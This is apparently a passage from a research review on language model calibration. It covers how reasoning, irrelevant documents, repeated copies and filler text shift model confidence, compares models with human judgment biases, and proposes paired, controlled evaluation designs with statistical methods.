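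The rise to 0.75 may be justified rather than inflated, even though nobody had provided any information about the House of Lancaster. If models keep correct answers more often than wrong ones when challenged, then keeping an answer is evidence that it is correct. This evidence is about the model's reliability, not English history, and it counts only if the model could have changed its answer. Elaborating on an answer that nobody has questioned is a much weaker test.

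### Why reasoning adds computation but not outside evidence

Many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which adds their own text to the context. This text comes from the question, the model's training and random sampling, so it adds no outside information. A perfect reasoner would already have worked out everything that follows from the question, so its own notes would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not change its confidence.

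Because models are not perfect reasoners, working through a problem can justify higher confidence. A model may become more confident that 17 × 24 is 408 after writing 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. These steps add no outside information, but they make the answer more likely to be right. If the model instead picks an answer and writes three paragraphs supporting it, it may not have checked anything. A rise in confidence after reasoning is therefore inflation only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in accuracy.

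*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes how longer reasoning could make a language model overconfident. In the paper's "lock-in" account, the model settles on a hypothesis in its first few words, and what it writes afterward tends to agree with that hypothesis. This growing agreement raises the model's confidence without making the hypothesis more likely to be correct. Suppose the first hypothesis is correct 60% of the time. If confidence rises from 70% after a short chain of reasoning to 90% after a long one, the calibration gap grows from 10 to 30 points. If the longer reasoning also corrects half of the mistakes, accuracy rises to 80% and the gap stays at 10 points.

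The paper's argument that more reasoning leads to more overconfidence depends on the assumption that models don't revise their first hypothesis. The paper tested the idea on 47 trick questions, using prompts that asked Llama 3.1 8B for different amounts of reasoning. Mean confidence in the table is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap | Reported ECE |
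|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

Confidence rose by about 3 points, but accuracy rose by as much as 28 points, so the model was half as overconfident with the most reasoning as with none. This is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Hiremath and Hiremath base their claim on ECE, which was highest with two or three sentences of reasoning. But ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so an ECE of 0.015 is inconsistent with a gap of 24.5 points. The ECE figures must be wrong or come from different data.

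The results from the step-by-step prompt fit the lock-in idea somewhat better, since it produced lower accuracy and slightly higher confidence than the shorter reasoning. With so few questions, this difference could easily be due to chance. Only 574 of the study's 1,368 responses were usable, and many of the others lacked a readable answer or confidence number. If models are more likely to leave out the confidence number when they are unsure, the remaining responses make them look too confident. The researchers also tested Llama 3.3 70B, but only without reasoning.

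Reasoning did much more harm in MedEVM, in which Feng and colleagues ran seven models with thinking mode off and on. An early diagnosis is one the model makes before it has enough facts, and accuracy covers only cases where the model gave a diagnosis. Each cell gives the result with thinking off, then on.

| Model | Early diagnoses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.1% / 99.7% | 10.9% / 11.3% | 0.654 / 0.898 |
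| Qwen3 14B | 78.6% / 99.7% | 30.5% / 12.0% | 0.780 / 0.901 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.3% / 99.6% | 59.2% / 13.9% | 0.550 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3 235B | 49.7% / 99.6% | 55.4% / 17.3% | 0.669 / 0.865 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 41.0% / 94.9% | 70.2% / 37.8% | 0.363 / 0.761 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 36.6% / 94.1% | 72.9% / 36.8% | 0.313 / 0.744 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6% / 97.3% | 70.5% / 28.5% | 0.368 / 0.397 |

With thinking on, every model diagnosed at least 94% of cases early, before the turn marked as providing sufficient evidence. Small errors in marking that turn don't explain this, because 85.5% to 98.4% of diagnoses were still early when those up to two turns ahead counted as on time. The four Qwen3 models were barely more accurate than guessing among ten options, so they probably stopped after only a few facts. The models seemed to substitute their own reasoning for the evidence still to come.

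The increase in ECE mostly reflects the drop in accuracy. With thinking on, the researchers measured confidence by letting the model write its reasoning and then reading the probability of each diagnosis. By that point, the reasoning has usually named a diagnosis, and the model only has to copy it. For the six Qwen models, the most likely diagnosis led the second most likely by an average of 99 to 100 percentage points. When confidence is always close to 100%, ECE is nearly the same as the error rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash had an average lead of only 36 points, and its ECE hardly rose even though its accuracy fell by 42 points.

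With thinking off, most models also read far more of the case before giving a diagnosis than they did with thinking on. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes a model worse at interpreting the same facts, or more confident about them. To test that, the researchers would have to stop both versions after the same number of facts and compare their accuracy and confidence.

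## Models and people compared on the same judgment tasks

No published study appears to have given language models Nisbett and colleagues' grade predictions or Troutman and Shanteau's bead samples. The closest experiments test how models use a stated base rate alongside an uninformative description, how they judge causes when the prompt contains irrelevant sentences, and how they combine prior beliefs with strong evidence. Several models ignored uninformative facts better than people do, but none of the experiments gave models and people the same evidence with the same irrelevant text added.

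### Base rates and an uninformative description

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, adapted a problem by Kahneman and Tversky. In their version, psychologists have written descriptions of 100 professors. Either 75 or 25 of the professors are computer scientists, and the rest are in the humanities. The model reads a randomly drawn description of a professor named Jason and gives the probability that he is a computer scientist. One version of the description says he is 30, married, childless, able, motivated and well liked. Another says he enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles. The table gives each model's average answer in percent.

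| Description and base rate | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, 75% | 75 | 75 | 75 | 71 | 75 | 75 |
| Uninformative, 25% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 27 | 50 | 25 |
| Typical computer scientist, 75% | 78 | 82 | 76 | 89 | 84 | 88 |
| Typical computer scientist, 25% | 74 | 79 | 65 | 76 | 77 | 83 |

Four of the six models kept to the base rate when the description was uninformative. Only Mistral Large moved far from it, and only when the base rate was low. In older studies with base rates of 70% and 30%, people gave average answers of 63% and 43%, which are closer to 50%, as in dilution. Those studies used different descriptions, so the comparison between people and models is rough.

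Jason's description may be somewhat informative, because it says he is a man. If 80% of the computer scientists and 50% of the humanities professors are men, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and the correct answers are 83% and 35%. The models that repeated the base rate may have followed a rule that bland descriptions don't matter, without weighing the details.

The typical description had the opposite effect. Changing the base rate from 25% to 75% multiplies the prior odds by 9, so it should also multiply the final odds by 9, regardless of the description. GPT-4o answered 74% at the low base rate. If that was right, it should have answered 96% at the high one, but it answered 78%. When Li and Rui replaced "indicate your probability" with "compute your probability", its answers became 67% and 95%, whose odds differ by a factor of about 9.

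They also included a problem that resembles the bead task. In one deck, two-thirds of the cards are marked X, and in the other, one-third are. Someone draws four cards from one of the decks and gets three X's and one O. One X and the O cancel out, which leaves two X's and odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the first deck. The five strongest models of mid-2024 answered correctly 93% of the time on average, so they usually gave the mixed pair no weight. But they saw all the cards at once and probably calculated the answer, whereas Shanteau's participants made an intuitive estimate after each pair.

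### Causal judgments with irrelevant text

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, gave more than 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 11 questions that 48 New York University undergraduates had answered for a 2017 study. Each question involves two causes of one effect. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Each question states whether some of these three conditions are present and asks for the probability of another, from 0 to 100. The questions don't give the strength of the causes, so they have no single correct answer, but some patterns of answers make more sense than others.

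One pattern is explaining away: if mobility is high, low interest in religion helps explain it, so urbanization should be judged less probable than if interest in religion were high. People lowered its probability by only about 10 points. In a companion paper, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), Dettki reports that 27 of 30 model configurations showed explaining away, 24 of them more strongly than people. A small effect isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who suspects that mobility has many unmentioned causes should explain away less.

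The other pattern concerns non-diagnostic information. When it is unknown whether mobility is high, learning about religion should not change the probability of urbanization, because the causes are supposed to be independent. People changed their answers anyway. Most models did not, though about eight configurations did when they answered directly. According to the prompt, each cause can bring about the effect independently, but this doesn't rule out that the two causes tend to occur together. The original researchers reversed the direction of the variables for some participants, which should cancel out most real-world associations.

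Dettki and colleagues then inserted irrelevant text among the causal statements, either placeholder Latin or a sentence from another story, such as an explanation of interest rates. They crossed this change with two others: replacing the variable names with meaningless strings, and asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer.

To summarize each model's answers, they fitted a formula for the probability of the effect:

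P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that the effect occurs without either. Irrelevant text made the formula fit worse, particularly when the names were meaningless. It also made models more likely to let one cause influence their judgment of the other, though still less than people did without irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed under any condition. The paper charts the sizes of these shifts.

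The greater damage with meaningless names may be due to the larger amount of added text. According to the master's thesis on the same experiments, *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025), irrelevant text lengthened the average direct prompt from 268 to 311 tokens when the names were meaningful, but from 134 to 434 when they were not. It made up about 14% of the lengthened prompt with meaningful names and 69% with meaningless ones.

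The thesis also reports that irrelevant text tended to raise b and lower the strengths of the causes. This resembles dilution because it can move predictions toward the middle. For example, if b rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and both strengths fall from 0.8 to 0.6, the predicted probability of the effect rises from 10% to 20% when both causes are absent and falls from 96% to 87% when both are present. Random errors could change the fitted values in the same way, and the worse fit suggests that there were more of them.

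Step-by-step reasoning restored much of the lost consistency, so models had probably become less consistent at least partly because they lost track of the causal statements. It also helped weak models when the prompt contained no irrelevant text. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and people's rose from 0.34 to 0.85, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 0.85. To measure consistency, the researchers fitted the formula to ten questions and used it to predict the answer to the eleventh. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of variation the formula explained rose from 0.933 to 0.941 for the median model and from 0.277 to 0.692 for the worst. For people it was 0.937.

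Nobody has given people the questions with irrelevant text, so the study doesn't show whether models are more or less distractible than people.

### How much weight models give to strong evidence

Irrelevant information can dilute evidence only if the evidence affects the judgment to begin with. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people from a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues. In the task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the probability that each is the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of them had performed surgery. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate the answer implied by its own estimates. The comparison included 420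 runs per model and 294 people.

Models and people both came close to the implied answers. But in at least 99% of runs, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the implied answer 100%. Claude gave exactly 100% in all 210 runs in which it estimated these percentages first. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%.

The lower answer doesn't have to mean that Claude underused the evidence, because the 0% may be rounded. If 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, the likelihood ratio is 30. A prior of 67% then becomes 98%, and a prior of 33% becomes 94%. Either way, the models were much closer to the right answer than Shanteau's participants, who gave two white beads too little weight. But the surgery evidence is a poor starting point for a dilution test, because it is so strong that it pushes answers close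 to the 100% ceiling.

The hypocrisy in the title refers to the result of a second study, with 840 runs per model and 348 people. After a similar problem about pilots, the models and people read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and that "Person X" considered the man more likely to be a doctor. They rated this judgment for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness on seven-point scales. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemn others for reasoning the models use themselves.

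The models' own numbers weaken this charge. If no nurse performs surgery, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong to think the man is more likely to be one. The charge is fairer against people, who often accepted that some nurses perform surgery.

### What each human explanation predicts for a model

Psychologists have explained dilution by averaging, typicality and conversational relevance. Each makes a different prediction about a model that already has good evidence and then receives uninformative text:

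| Explanation | Clearly unrelated text | Uninformative text that suits the answer | Telling the model the text is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Confidence falls toward chance | Confidence falls toward chance | Little change, unless the model then leaves the text out |
| Typicality | Confidence falls or stays the same | Confidence rises | Little change |
| Conversational relevance | Confidence falls if the text seems meant as a clue | Depends on what the text seems meant to suggest | The effect disappears |

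If a person or model averages the documents with equal weights, irrelevant ones should lower confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the gold document supports one at 95%, and each irrelevant document counts as 50%. Confidence should then fall to 73% after one irrelevant document, 65% after two and 61% after three. The attention mechanism gives only a superficial reason to expect this in language models. An attention head, the component that draws on earlier text, computes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so any weight on irrelevant words leaves less for the evidence. But training can reduce that weight to almost nothing, and averaging internal signals is not the same as averaging probabilities.

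Most of the results do not fit equal-weight averaging. When the answer was also present, unrelated documents before the question barely changed the confidence of the models Ozaki and colleagues tested, and irrelevant passages raised the confidence of those Liu and colleagues tested. Mistral Large's 50% for Jason and the shift in the causal judgments do fit. People's reactions to weak arguments also give the averaging account some support. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), supporting arguments written by language models raised people's ratings of implausible answers but lowered their ratings of highly plausible ones. This would happen if people judged an argument to be worth, say, 70 out of 100 and averaged that value with their initial rating. However, ratings near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, which could also explain the lower ratings.

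**Typicality.** If models judge by resemblance, the content of uninformative text should matter more than its length. Text full of things associated with the answer should raise a model's confidence, while unrelated text, such as a soup recipe, should not. Models from 2024 did often judge by resemblance, as their neglect of base rates in the Jason problem shows.

Li and Rui also tested a second character, Adam, a graduate student who loves animals and is curious about plants. GPT-4o estimated that about 2% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, but gave Adam a 44% chance of being one of them. It also estimated that the description had an 81% chance of fitting a student in that field and a 75% chance of fitting any other student. Li and Rui call the description non-diagnostic because the likelihood ratio is only 1.09.

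The 75% is implausible. GPT-4o gave the description a 20% chance of fitting a business student and a 44% chance of fitting a computer science student. Given the sizes it estimated for those fields, the 75% could be right only if the description fit about 95% of students in all remaining fields, a higher share than in agriculture itself. The description was surely evidence, and GPT-4o misjudged how diagnostic it was. The result shows judgment by resemblance, but it doesn't show that uninformative details made the model more confident.

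Experiments with documents provide little support for typicality as an explanation. Liu and colleagues found that topical and unrelated passages had similar effects. No one seems to have varied how well an irrelevant document fits the answer while holding its length and diagnosticity constant.

A model trained on human writing may have learned that people usually include text for a reason. If so, irrelevant documents should have more effect when the user seems to have chosen them than when the prompt says that a program drew them at random. Placeholder Latin should also have less effect than a readable sentence about interest rates, because it is unlikely to be a hint. Comparing the two kinds of text in the causal task would be an easy way to test this.

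Existing evidence is indirect. Jhang found that models changed their judgments less when the prompt attributed new information to someone, but that information was diagnostic. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) had people and models rate the background assumptions of "if" sentences, such as the assumption in "If Ann is a diver, she will bring her wetsuit" that Ann owns a wetsuit. When the "if" clause was unrelated to the assumption, people's ratings closely followed how likely the assumption was in the first place. People could evidently ignore irrelevant content, although they had no earlier evidence for it to dilute.

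### Falls in confidence that are not dilution

Irrelevant text can lower a model's average confidence even if its confidence in every answer it keeps is unchanged. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence. With irrelevant documents added, it keeps 80 of its answers at 90%, refuses 10 questions with a reported confidence of zero, and switches to a different answer at 60% on the other 10. Its average confidence falls from 90% to 78%. In a human dilution experiment, by contrast, participants judge the same hypothesis throughout, such as whether the beads came from the mostly white box.

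Lost accuracy is harder to separate from dilution. A model that fails to find the gold document among irrelevant ones has less usable evidence, so it should be less confident. Participants in Kohl and colleagues' pixel experiment were in a similar position, because white pixels made the colors harder to compare. Strictly, dilution occurs only when the model finds and correctly interprets the evidence but gives it less weight.

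The word "dilution" can mislead. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) uses "context dilution" to mean padding legal questions with blocks of 10 or 30 filler sentences, and measures whether models still answer correctly. The effect varied among the OpenAI models it tested, and the same edit sometimes moved their accuracy in opposite directions. These results don't show whether a model that still understands the evidence becomes less sure of it.

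### What a matched test needs

A fair comparison needs the same items for people and models, including the same irrelevant details. It also needs new human data, since Highhouse and colleagues could not replicate dilution in the grade task. Models may have read the original problems and their solutions, so Li and Rui wrote new descriptions.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, provides a partial human baseline for comparison with models. It includes the original version of the Jason problem, which describes a man named Jack who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. People gave an average probability of 52% that Jack was an engineer when 30 of the 100 people were engineers, and 68% when 70 were. The odds implied by these averages differ by a factor of 1.9, but under Bayes' rule they should differ by a factor of 5.4. Researchers could give models the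 same wording and scale, but they would still need to collect human answers to versions with irrelevant details added.

Researchers must also establish that the details are uninformative. For descriptions of people, they could repeat Tetlock and Boettger's pretest with both human raters and separate model runs, because models may rate a detail as informative when students don't. GPT-4o's ratings of Adam show that model ratings alone aren't sufficient. Tasks with beads or cards need no ratings, but models may simply calculate the answer, so a good test would use both these tasks and descriptions of people.

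The response scale alone can create differences between people and models. In the causal study, people moved a slider that started at 50, while models typed a number. If some people left the slider near its starting point, they would look more moderate than the models. Both groups should type a number and have the same option to decline.

People and models also have to receive the material in the same order. In the causal study, the undergraduates learned the story, took a test on it and then answered with a diagram in view, whereas the models received everything in one prompt. Vitali and Banaji kept the steps in the same order for both, and found that asking for the percentages first changed the models' answers more than people's. In the pilot problem, it changed only the models' answers. A dilution test should therefore ask people and models for judgments at the same points, and put the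 irrelevant details before the evidence for half of each group and after it for the other half.

Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to answers from different people. Claude's 210 identical answers show that it responds very consistently to one prompt, but not how it would respond to another wording. The researchers would learn more from many different items with a few runs each. They should also publish individual answers, because averages can hide resets to 50% like those Albertazzi and colleagues found.

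## Evaluation designs that separate evidence use from confidence inflation

Most of the experiments described so far lack a comparison that would help explain their results, such as a control of the same length or a measure of accuracy alongside confidence. A single experiment can include all the necessary comparisons if it uses the same questions under every condition.

### One question in thirteen contexts

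Suppose researchers have 500 questions, each with a gold document of about 200 words. In the baseline condition, the model gets the question and its gold document. Useless text added alongside the gold document doesn't look like the result of a failed search.

The researchers add one of four kinds of text in blocks of 200 words. Neutral filler, such as a description of a landscape, makes no factual claims relevant to the question. Irrelevant documents are randomly chosen gold documents from other questions. Copies repeat the question's own gold document. Independent documents support the same answer with information their writers gathered separately. With one, two or four blocks added, each question has thirteen contexts, making 6,500 prompts in total. Experiments of this size can be cheap. Shao and colleagues paid $99.45 for 57,600 replies from four commercial models, although each prompt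 contained only six short reports.

Only the independent documents should raise an ideal reader's confidence. Copies can justify some increase in a real model's confidence, because a model that misinterprets a document the first time may interpret it correctly the second time. As with reasoning, only a rise in confidence beyond the rise in accuracy counts as inflation.

### What each control rules out

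| Rival explanation for a change in confidence | Control |
|---|---|
| The prompt is longer | Give filler and documents the same number of tokens |
| The prompt has more separate records | Put the same words in one record or in several |
| The gold document has moved | Put it first, in the middle and last equally often in every condition |
| The model already knew the answer | Use invented entities, or also run each question without documents |
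| The model has switched answers | Measure confidence in a fixed answer as well as in the current one |
| The model refuses more questions | Count refusals and keep those questions in the analysis |

Adding documents to a prompt increases both its length and its record count, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Liu, Zhou and Wang used prompts with six labelled slots, kept every label in place and varied only how many slots held text. A similar design could separate the two effects here. Every prompt would have five labelled slots, and the baseline would leave four of them empty. A side experiment could then put 800 words of filler in one slot or spread the same words over four.

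Researchers can also hold length constant by replacing one kind of text with another. Metales and colleagues compared a prompt containing ten copies of a report with one containing three copies and seven reports about other claims. Both prompts contain ten reports, so the number of reports can't explain a difference in results.

A model's prior knowledge can hide the effect of copies. In the same study, three copies led phi4 to accept 90% of false claims about invented people, but only 24% of false claims that contradicted facts the models could know. A test using only familiar facts would have made phi4 look much less susceptible to repetition.

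When a model gives no usable answer, researchers can analyze the data both with and without a substitute value. Shao and colleagues substituted the prior probability for 11 failed replies, then repeated the analysis without the affected cases and got nearly the same result. This agreement would be less reassuring if a model refused a third of the questions, as Qwen2.5 7B did when Zhou and colleagues gave it ten useless documents. In that case, it is better to ask the model to choose an answer and rate it even if it would otherwise decline, and to report the refusal rate from a separate run.

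Copying can also inflate token-level confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that AI search agents copy most of what they write from retrieved text, and that copied words tend to have higher probabilities. In all twenty combinations of model and question set, questions the paper classes as impossible still received 82% to 97% of the peak confidence score. Scoring only the final answer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an answer such as a person's name may also be copied. The copies condition is especially vulnerable because it repeats the answer's exact words. Researchers should therefore use stated confidence or P(True) alongside token scores.

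### Choosing filler and placing it

Filler must not affect the question, and whether it does depends on its position as well as its content. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* shows some of the difficulties. It tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) on 100 four-option questions from LEXam, a law exam benchmark. The filler was third-person sentences about beautiful scenery, with no instructions, legal terms or numbers.

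One version had a block of filler before the question and another after it, each 10 or 30 sentences long. The other had two filler sentences between consecutive sentences of the question and between the answer options. Accuracy generally fell in both versions, and the ranking of the models changed.

Filler before or after the question tests whether the model can find an intact question, while filler inside it tests whether the model can decide which sentences belong. One of the paper's sample questions concerns the value of real estate in the Swiss canton of Lucerne. A sentence about a beautiful lake would be harmless before this question. If the sentence appeared in the middle, the model could reasonably take the lake for a feature of the property, so the filler might be evidence of the property's value, or at least look like it.

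The researchers chose descriptions of scenery as a best case and expect text closer to the legal subject to do more harm. Scenery is the right choice for measuring the effect of length, since legal text might contain a clue, but it probably makes models look more robust than they would be when people describe their own legal problems. A full design needs both neutral filler to control for length and irrelevant documents as a more realistic test.

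Two other features make the results hard to interpret. The researchers removed all line breaks from the padded prompts so that formatting would not reveal the question. A drop in accuracy could come from the lost formatting rather than the filler, and testing prompts without line breaks or filler would have separated these effects. The researchers also counted only correct answers, so we can't tell from the results whether filler led to more wrong answers or more failures to answer. With 100 questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.6 points, which is too large to detect small effects. The researchers describe the experiment as a starting point for discussion. Asking the model for its confidence in each answer would make the experiment a test of calibration drift.

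### A worked example

Suppose the thirteen-context experiment gives these results for an invented model at the highest dose of four added blocks:

| Context | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold document alone | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| With filler | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| With irrelevant documents | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| With copies | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| With independent support | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

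If the researchers had tested only the gold document alone and the independent support, the model would look excellent. Its confidence rose by 11 points, its accuracy rose by 12, and its calibration gap shrank slightly. The other conditions show that most of the rise in confidence had nothing to do with the new evidence. Comparing each row with the one above it divides the rise into four steps:

| Comparison | What changes | Confidence | Accuracy |
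|---|---|---|---|
| Filler minus gold alone | More text | +3 points | 0 |
| Irrelevant documents minus filler | The text consists of factual documents | +4 points | −1 point |
| Copies minus irrelevant documents | The documents repeat the support | +3 points | +1 point |
| Independent support minus copies | The support is new | +1 point | +12 points |

New evidence accounts for all of the 12-point gain in accuracy but only 1 point of the 11-point gain in confidence. The other 10 points appear even when the added documents are copies. This model's confidence depends far more on the amount of text, and how much that text looks like support, than on the evidence.

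Length alone doesn't explain the result, because filler of the same length raised confidence by only 3 points. Part of the 3-point difference between copies and irrelevant documents could come from relevance rather than repetition, since the copies are more relevant to the question. Testing documents on the same subject that don't bear on the answer would help separate the two effects.

### Changes in log-odds

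Percentage points are easy to read but understate changes near 100%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 raises a probability of 0.80 to 0.90, but raises 0.98 only to 0.991. In log-odds, the two changes are equal. For question i in condition k, the change from the baseline is:

dᵢₖ = ln( pᵢₖ / (1 − pᵢₖ) ) − ln( pᵢ₀ / (1 − pᵢ₀) )

Here p is the model's confidence in a fixed answer, and the 0 marks the baseline. Researchers calculate this difference for every question and then take the average. If every question in the example had the average confidence, the results would be:

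| Added text | Change in log-odds | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Irrelevant documents | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| Copies | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| Independent support | 0.93 | 2.53 |

The first three ratios should be 1, but four copies shifted the model's confidence as much as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would.

Subtracting the change after a placebo from the change after informative text gives the response to the information itself. In this example, the result is 0.73 with filler as the placebo, 0.41 with irrelevant documents and 0.12 with copies, so researchers have to say which placebo they used. They also have to report both changes, because the difference grows if a measure wrongly falls after a placebo. P(Sufficient) often fell this way in the guessing games of Zhang and colleagues.

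Reports of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds and cannot become more extreme. Shao and colleagues limited probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 and checked their results with limits of 0.000001 and 0.999999. The choice of limits matters most when models often report 100%. A rise from 99% to 100% increases the log-odds by 2.3 with the first limits and by 9.2 with the second, so a few such answers could dominate the average. Researchers should also report the change in percentage points.

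Testing several doses shows whether confidence keeps rising as copies are added. Suppose confidence is 0.80 with no copies, 0.87 with one, 0.89 with two and 0.90 with four. A straight line fitted to the log-odds has a slope of 0.18 per copy, but the first copy adds 0.51 and the last two add only 0.05 each. Using the slope to predict the effect of twenty copies would greatly overestimate it. The slope is a useful summary for comparing kinds of text, but the results at each dose should accompany it.

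### Intervals and claims of no drift

Using the same questions in every condition makes small changes much easier to detect. Some questions are easy and some are hard, and this variation cancels when researchers subtract one condition from another on the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general, because they reduce noise without any extra data. The variance of a paired difference is:

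Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.9 between them when the questions are the same. With 500 questions per condition, the standard error of the difference is 0.30 points if both conditions use the same questions, but 0.95 if they use different ones. The 1-point difference between copies and independent support would be clear in the paired experiment but indistinguishable from chance in the unpaired one.

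Pairing can also reveal changes that cancel out in an average. When Metales and colleagues replaced one report with three copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more false claims overall, with its answers changing to "true" for 22 of 80 claims and away from "true" for 12. Llama 3.2's answers changed to "true" for 52 claims and away from "true" for none.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in each contrast by resampling questions. They draw 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keep all thirteen results for each question together. They recalculate every contrast and repeat the process, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each contrast is its 95% confidence interval. Treating the 6,500 answers as independent would be wrong, because thirteen answers to one question provide less information about other questions than thirteen answers to different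 ones.

Questions that share a document must also be resampled together. Liu, Zhou and Wang grouped 101 debatable claims into 49 sets of related claims and resampled the sets. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error. Resampling is unnecessary for simple averages, according to the paper, because a formula gives their standard errors, but it is useful for statistics such as ECE.

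With twelve comparisons against the baseline, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46% if the tests were independent and nothing had any effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an overall test for several sets of scores on the same questions, which reduces to the ordinary paired test when there are only two sets. Researchers can also choose a few main contrasts in advance, such as copies minus filler and independent support minus copies, and label the rest as exploratory.

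Showing that confidence does not drift requires an equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that failing to detect a difference is not evidence that two conditions are equivalent, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and the other a fall larger than the margin. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

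Suppose the equivalence margin is 2 points, and a model's confidence changes by 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.5. The 90% interval runs from −2.0 to +3.0, which includes zero but extends past the margin, so the experiment can't establish either drift or equivalence. Under the assumptions above, if the true drift is zero, an experiment needs about 390 paired questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point. Without pairing, it needs about 3,900 per condition.

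A detectable change can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared the accuracy of 12 models on English and Korean versions of logic puzzles, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models showed a detectable difference, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so the accuracy of all 12 counted as equivalent in the two languages.

The margin therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between raters. Shao and colleagues set their margin at a quarter of the effect they would expect if arranging reports by source made models respond to the dependence between the reports. A similar rule for the invented model might set the margin at a quarter of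 its 12-point accuracy gain, or 3 points. The 90% interval for filler runs from 2.5 to 3.5 points, which extends past that margin, so the researchers could not claim that filler leaves this model's confidence unchanged.

### Why lower calibration error is not enough

The invented model is overconfident in all five contexts, by 12 points on average. Simply subtracting 0.12 from every confidence makes it look much better:

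| Context | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold document alone | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| With filler | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| With irrelevant documents | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| With copies | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| With independent support | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.05 |

If all answers within a context have the same confidence, each context's ECE is the absolute difference between its confidence and its accuracy, and the average ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.04. But copies still raise confidence by 10 points and independent support raises it by 11, so the model uses evidence no better than before.

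Combining the contexts hides the problem because the average gap is zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid this in conversations by calculating ECE separately at each turn. The equivalent here is to calculate it for each kind of text and each dose.

Subtracting a constant leaves the contrasts unchanged only in percentage points. In log-odds, the effect of copies falls from 0.81 to 0.51, which could look like progress. Temperature scaling, a common correction, instead divides all log-odds by a constant. Dividing by 2 halves both the effect of copies and the response to independent support, so the ratio between them stays at 0.87. Reporting this ratio therefore shows whether a correction has helped the model distinguish repetition from evidence or only made it less responsive to everything.

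### An axiomatic test of uncertainty scores

Researchers can also set rules for how uncertainty should change and count how often a model's scores break them. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, propose five such rules, called axioms. Each compares a model's answer without documents to its answer with them. Soudani and colleagues assume that the documents are factually correct and do not contradict one another on the question.

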